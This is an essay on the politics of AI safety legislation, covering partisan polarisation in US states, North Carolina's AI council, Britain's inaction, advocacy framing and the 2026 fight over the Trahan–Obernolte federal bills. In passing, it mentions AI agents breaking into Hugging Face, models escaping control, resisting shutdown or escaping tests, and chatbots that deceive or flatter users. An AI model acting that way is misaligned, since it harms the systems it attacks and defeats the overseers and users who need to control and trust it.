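The votes in Illinois and New York suggest that frontier oversight can still win support from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state AI policy loses bipartisan support. They surveyed 129 state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four laws, one from Idaho, one from Illinois (with a later amendment) and two from Colorado.

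Among the legislators, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 73% saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties did not differ significantly on either question, but they disagreed about methods. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor formal regulation (67% versus 38%). Republicans preferred less formal oversight and gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

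Only about 2% of the offices that received the survey replied, and none of those were in California. About 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a 15-point gap between the parties. The apparent agreement is therefore less certain than the disagreement over methods, which was large enough to detect even in a small sample.

The case studies show how the same technology can unite or divide legislators. Idaho's 2019 bill concerned software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its sponsor first wanted proof that the software was free of racial bias, which other legislators disputed. The bill passed unanimously after he dropped this demand and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software works. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release more defendants without bail, helped write the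 bill.

In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported requiring employers to tell applicants when software analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Insurers and civil rights groups disagreed over Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. The next year, the state's stricter law on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had testified for it, and the industry witnesses were few and poorly organised.

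Jacobson and the Schiffs identify four things that can turn AI into a partisan fight: how advocates define the problem, what remedy they want, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy field it falls under. Advocates can try to place an AI bill in a field where the parties are less divided, a tactic the paper calls "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator who treats police software as a question of public access to information may avoid the usual argument about crime.

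The survey and the four cases predate the frontier laws, but they suggest that being intangible can help an issue. Racial discrimination in hiring is far more tangible than a model that escapes control, yet it divided the parties because they had already fought over race and regulation for decades. Neither party had an established position on runaway AI, so moderate duties such as publishing a safety plan could pass as a sensible precaution, as Idaho's transparency rule did.

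That agreement may be shallow. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans accept light rules to avoid stricter ones, while some Democrats accept them as a first step. If so, a proposal to let officials block a model's release should lose more Republican votes than a reporting rule would, even if both parties take the danger equally seriously. The researchers looked only at laws that passed, so they can't show how many AI bills died because they became partisan.

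### Whether state oversight is mostly symbolic

A law can also pass easily because it changes very little. Gaikwad and colleagues examined this possibility in North Carolina by interviewing nine members of the state's AI council and closely reading official documents. They studied the state's own use of AI, for example in decisions about benefits, so their evidence is more relevant to how governments regulate themselves than to how they regulate frontier developers.

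North Carolina's agencies must keep lists of their AI systems, monitor those systems, and notify people they may affect, but the policy expressly creates no enforceable rights. A person refused benefits can use the ordinary appeals process, but has no specific right to learn that AI was involved or to challenge its role. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance" because the state can see its AI systems well before the people affected can do anything about them.

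One explanation is symbolism in Edelman's sense, which reassures the public without changing much. Another is limited capacity, since a governor can order agencies to make a list, but a right to complain needs legislation, staff and money. Council members described overworked officials, and one thought companies were "begging for guardrails". The researchers don't choose between these explanations but suggest a test. In its plan, the state promises a public feedback system by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. If officials miss those dates and cite the plan as proof that people are protected, the symbolic explanation will look much stronger.

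SB 735, another bill in the state, is closer to frontier oversight. It would make developers report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, but it has sat in a Senate committee since March 2025. A 2024 law against AI-made sexual images of children, however, is in force and carries criminal penalties. The victims and offenders in those cases are easy to identify, while a safety incident at a developer may have no victim a legislator can name.

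The frontier laws do more than North Carolina's lists because they bind companies and carry penalties. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a repeat violation would cost at most $3 million in Illinois but up to $600 million in the EU. A large company could treat the Illinois fine as a minor expense, though it might care more about the publicity.

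Scott Wisor of Secure AI considers the Illinois law a major advance but has pointed out a more basic weakness in its audits. Auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a company could follow a poor plan, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. He wants outside evaluators to judge the risks directly. How symbolic the law turns out to be will depend a good deal on whether legislators require this or treat a passed audit as proof of safety.

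### Why Britain has no frontier law

Britain had a head start on all of these governments. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. His government set up an institute to test advanced models, but he did not want to rush into regulation. The Labour Party won the next election after promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but more than two years later it has not introduced a bill to create them.

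The summit put AI safety in front of the world's press, and ControlAI has recruited more than a hundred supporters in Parliament, so lack of attention isn't a convincing explanation. British ministers control most of the House of Commons' time. A backbencher can introduce a bill, as Wiener did in California, but it will rarely become law unless the government gives it time. Unlike American campaigners, British ones also can't take a rejected bill to another legislature with similar powers over technology companies.

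Ministers had reason to wait because they wanted AI investment to revive a weak economy and, after Trump returned to office, were wary of a dispute with the United States over rules that would mostly affect American companies. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A fight over copyright also took up much of Parliament's time for AI. Musicians and authors had strong public sympathy, and in 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons over the issue.

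The institute may have made a law seem less urgent. Several leading developers voluntarily let it test their models, which gives ministers some of the information a law would provide. This access helps officials understand the danger, but a company can withdraw it, and the institute can't stop a release if it finds something alarming.

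## Whether to argue for AI safety through more tangible issues

Advocates won frontier AI laws in three states without much public attention. Congress has been harder to persuade, and people who want federal oversight disagree about how to argue for it. Some tie it to issues voters already worry about, such as jobs, children or hacking. Others say openly that AI could kill everyone. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht recommends keeping frontier safety out of popular debate for as long as possible. Nobody has compared these strategies in a controlled way over the life of a bill. Most of the evidence comes from campaigners and advisers whose organisations, bills or careers depend partly on the answer.

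### Starting with what voters already care about

Campaigners who start with a familiar harm have a larger audience, and they can recruit organisations that have no particular interest in frontier models. Even legislators who have never thought about loss of control have heard from parents and workers. In Social Change Lab's British trial, human extinction was also the least effective of the eleven harms tested at getting people to act.

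The 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress against preemption in June 2026 show how broad such a coalition can be. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 were Democrats, 98 were Republicans and one was an independent. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, a release from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), presented the letter as a warning about risks to children, workers and communities. Safety groups could hardly have gathered such a broad group by talking about extinction, though state legislators also had an interest in protecting their own powers.

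Tying a frontier measure to a popular issue can also protect it during negotiations. In early 2026, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* warned that negotiators might drop a separate frontier provision once it got in the way of something voters cared about more. He advised building the two together. For example, a child-safety bill could require tests for whether a model flatters or deceives its users, as well as age checks. A regulator that learned to test children's chatbots for deception would have some of the skills needed to test a frontier model.

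Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a hopeful precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material on social media, and her father's campaign helped build support for regulation. The Act also covers terrorism, fraud and other illegal content, so sympathy for children helped give a regulator much wider duties. But those duties all concern what people do and see online. A child-safety law would have to extend much further to cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

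### Saying that AI could cause a catastrophe

The best argument for raising AI safety directly is that legislators tend to give people what they ask for. If parents ask for safer chatbots, a committee can require age checks, declare success and move on. A legislator who supported audits to protect children also has little reason to defend a clause on loss of control when lobbyists want it removed. And someone who has never heard why a model might resist being shut down may not recognise the next incident as a warning.

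ControlAI has had some success arguing directly from extinction. The statement it asks members of the UK Parliament to support mentions extinction, calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and notes that the government promised such rules. ControlAI needs to persuade a few hundred legislators in private meetings rather than the wider public, so the poor results of extinction messages in public tests matter less to it. However, backbenchers risk little by signing, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI. ControlAI also exists to prevent extinction from AI, so it would find it awkward to conclude that the argument doesn't work.

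Irreplaceable aims its call for a halt at the wider public. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation. He needs a large movement for this, like the nuclear freeze campaign that the group took as its model.

The nuclear freeze campaign made a demand anyone could understand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, perhaps a million people rallied in New York for disarmament. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year, but the Senate didn't, and the United States kept building weapons. Historians still argue about how much the movement contributed to the 1987 arms control treaty. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence that such a demand can win attention than that it can become law.

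People who warn openly of catastrophe can still support measures short of a halt to AI development. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers extinction very likely, called the much milder FRONTIER Act a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

### Why Leicht distrusts public attention

Leicht starts by arguing that voters will notice AI is important, because AI companies will be among the most valuable in the world and data centres will keep appearing, but will find it much harder to tell what AI has caused. Benefits such as faster economic growth are spread thinly, whereas a round of layoffs in one town is easy to see. Some of the dangers that worry Leicht most, including biological misuse and unpredictable agents, may not be visible until something goes badly wrong.

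Politicians will have to talk about AI anyway, and the easiest way is to link it to what they already campaign on. In Leicht's examples, Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, came to advocate a pause, and Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, came to criticize AI developers. Support for a policy then depends more on how voters feel about corporations or the cost of living than on whether the policy would make a model safer. If unemployment rose for an unrelated reason, voters might blame AI and demand a law about jobs. They might lose interest if unemployment fell, even though frontier models would be just as dangerous.

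Leicht doesn't think this matters equally for every policy. Public anger works well for blocking policies, as it did against attempts to override state AI laws, because the opponents only had to agree on what they disliked. It is also necessary for policies like large-scale redistribution, which legislators would never agree to without public pressure. But he thinks a badly designed law on frontier AI could do harm, for example by encouraging companies to use their best models only internally. He would prefer experts, companies and legislators to settle such rules before the public takes much interest.

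The events of 2026 partly support him. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the bills on rogue agents dealt mainly with hacking, which legislators already understood. But more attention does not always make proposals cruder. Representative Lori Trahan's November outline, written when AI was far more prominent than it had been in June, was stricter about frontier models than her earlier bill and at least as detailed.

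Leicht accepts that delaying public debate is hard to defend democratically, and writes that this troubles him. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their terms, after which voters can judge the result. A harder problem is that he also wants advocates and companies to spend political money on persuading politicians not to raise the subject. This looks a lot like the agenda denial that Cobb and Ross described, even though Leicht's purpose is to get a good law passed. It would also give more influence to policy experts, including Leicht himself.

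His strategy also depends on the campaigners he criticises. He expects companies to compromise because they fear an angry public will demand harsher rules, and they have less to fear if nobody is making the public angry.

### The advertisements against Lori Trahan

A dispute in the summer of 2026 tested these ideas. On 4 June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from which the FRONTIER Act later grew. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and have licensed auditors check them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could have cost them up to $1 million a day. In return, states would have lost the power, for three years, to regulate how companies develop models. The draft's safety content was substantive,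 since it included many of the safety rules in state frontier laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

Opponents had organised before the draft came out on 4 June. In a letter of 21 May, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trahan to reject any deal that preempted state AI laws. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* describes a petition that ARI started with groups including Public Citizen, Encode and a local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible. On 1 June, ARI announced advertisements in Trahan's district.

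MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, described the two advertisements, part of a six-figure campaign. One played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, a suicide and a school shooting. The other used footage of 1960s civil rights protests and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that the campaign did not address the draft's safety merits. He also admitted that he liked the draft and wished safety groups had taken it more seriously.

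In a statement published in MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said he wanted to mobilise "a broad coalition of constituents" and argued that Congress had many ways to pass AI safeguards without removing state protections. ARI announced the advertisements before the public could read the audit rules, which may explain some of the silence about them. But ARI did not change its position when the draft appeared. Carson objected that the draft would turn the "floor" set by state laws into a federal "ceiling", according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*.

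ARI also had a substantive reason to talk about children. In April, *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026) had criticised the White House's legislative framework for blocking state rules on how companies build models. Carson argued that under the framework, a state could still punish people for sharing sexual images of children, but could not deal with the problem while a company was developing the model.

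In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) partly agreed. He works on catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI and has long wanted the federal government to build expertise on the subject. He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far. But he expected courts to judge state laws by their practical effects and strike down any that companies could obey only by changing how they develop models. The draft would then almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material, and might also displace some state laws on children's chatbots. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its drafters narrowed that clause.

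The advertisements exaggerated a real problem. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan told Hendrix (2026) that the draft preserved general laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, along with states' power over how people use AI. According to MASSterList, Carson conceded in a *Boston Globe* article that many state rules on models already in use would survive.

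Supporting a deal would also have hurt ARI's relations with its allies. Child-safety groups and labour unions had helped to defeat earlier attempts at preemption, and Leicht thinks most of them would never have traded state laws for narrow rules on frontier safety. He also notes that ARI is connected to the campaign-funding network Public First. A group with that connection needs allies it can call on again.

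It could still have praised the safety rules while opposing the draft, as the Alliance for Secure AI did. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected preemption, according to ArcaMax. By contrast, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She thus gave no value to audits of frontier developers, which is the attitude Leicht objects to.

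Trahan used a tangible issue too. In a May op-ed, she compared the threat from AI to the closure of a clothing factory in Haverhill, in her district. She wrote that she could not tell workers there that Congress had decided to wait "for a more opportune moment". Voters thus heard about jobs from one side and children from the other, although the draft's strictest rules concerned catastrophes.

Leicht feared that the advertisements had scared off potential cosponsors and would discourage other politicians from seeking compromises on safety. The four other House members who had backed the June draft all joined Trahan and Obernolte in introducing the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The campaign therefore did not drive away the members already involved, but nobody can count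 those who considered joining and decided against it.

### Whether a borrowed issue leads to frontier oversight

People who favour raising tangible issues and those who favour arguing for AI safety directly disagree mostly about what happens after a legislator becomes interested. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe don't crowd out worry about present harms. Even so, worry about present harms may never lead to support for frontier oversight.

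Whether to argue for AI safety through more tangible issues probably depends a lot on the remedy. The examples in this table are illustrative, and most of the remedies in the last column would need some extra work to apply to catastrophic risk.

| Borrowed issue | Remedy that does little for frontier oversight | Remedy that might also help with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Children and chatbots | Age checks | Tests for deception and flattery before release |
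| Jobs | A retraining fund | Regular reports on what work new models can do |
| Electricity bills | Data centres pay for the grid | Disclosure of which sites train the largest models |
| Cyberattacks | Faster repair of software flaws | Reports to the government when agents get out of a test |

Legislators have good reasons to choose remedies from the middle column, which are simpler and address what voters complained about. December's energy permitting law is one such remedy, and it doesn't give anyone the power to examine a model. Cyberattacks are the most promising of the four issues because the same report can be useful both to people who worry about hacking and to those who worry about loss of control.

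California's laws of September 2026 made audits compulsory for children's chatbots and optional for frontier models. The chatbot law could become a first step towards frontier oversight if legislators later extend compulsory audits to frontier developers, or a substitute for it if they cite the law as proof that they have dealt with AI safety.

In Trahan's case, talk about children helped defend state laws, including the frontier AI laws, but it did not produce agreement on what should replace them. Leicht points out that the coalition against preemption shared an opponent but agreed much less on what federal law should require.

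Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) itself remained interested in frontier safety. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its statement on the July bill, Carson objected that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. A group can evidently talk to voters about protecting children while still talking to Congress about catastrophic risks. The danger is that allies who joined to protect children will leave when negotiations turn to rules for releasing frontier models.

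### Whether waiting improves the terms

Opposing the June draft made more sense if a better bill was likely to follow. At the start of the year, Leicht wrote that Democrats could probably get better terms in the next Congress on any law being offered at the time. Axios made a similar prediction in June, provided Democrats won the House. The proposals did become stricter over the following months.

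| Proposal | Main safety rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Safety plans and audits every six months | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models |
| July FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and a way for the government to halt deployment | Narrower preemption, but with no end date |
| September Senate draft | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Federal law overrides state laws |
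| Trahan's November outline | Continuous assessment inside the largest companies | Federal rules are a minimum |

The September row comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation is the source for the missing end date in July, though according to Keith, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year clause in December. The terms on state laws, at least, got worse in one respect before they improved.

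Pressure from ARI and its allies may have helped. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the June draft. But Trahan had called that draft an "opening bid", so she expected to change it anyway. The break-ins by AI agents became public in July, and Democrats won the House in November. Either event could have strengthened the proposals even without advertisements.

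A stricter proposal is only better if it has a reasonable chance of becoming law. Suppose a bill next year would do 50% more good than this year's and is just as likely to pass. Waiting is worthwhile unless the delay loses more than a third of the later bill's benefit. But if the later bill has a 6% chance of passing and this year's has a 10% chance, waiting is worse even if the delay loses none of that benefit, because 1.5 times 6% is 9%, less than 10%.

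The harm from delay is hard to estimate. Bullock worries that without a law, officials will deal with dangerous models case by case, using powers that Congress designed for other purposes. They did this in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. However, states can keep passing laws while Congress waits, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement a month after the draft appeared. Bullock also fears that a weak federal law could keep the rules of 2026 in place for years while the models become more dangerous.

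ARI probably gave up little by fighting the June draft, since Leicht himself thought it was almost certain to fail. Advocates could lose much more by turning down a bill in 2027. Leicht expects a short period after the midterms in which members of both parties want to pass something on AI. He thinks it will end around the close of 2027, when presidential candidates start to build national profiles, because a politician who wants to campaign on an issue has a reason to leave it unsettled. Advocates who reject a decent bill in spring 2027 in the hope of a better one could end up negotiating during a primary campaign.
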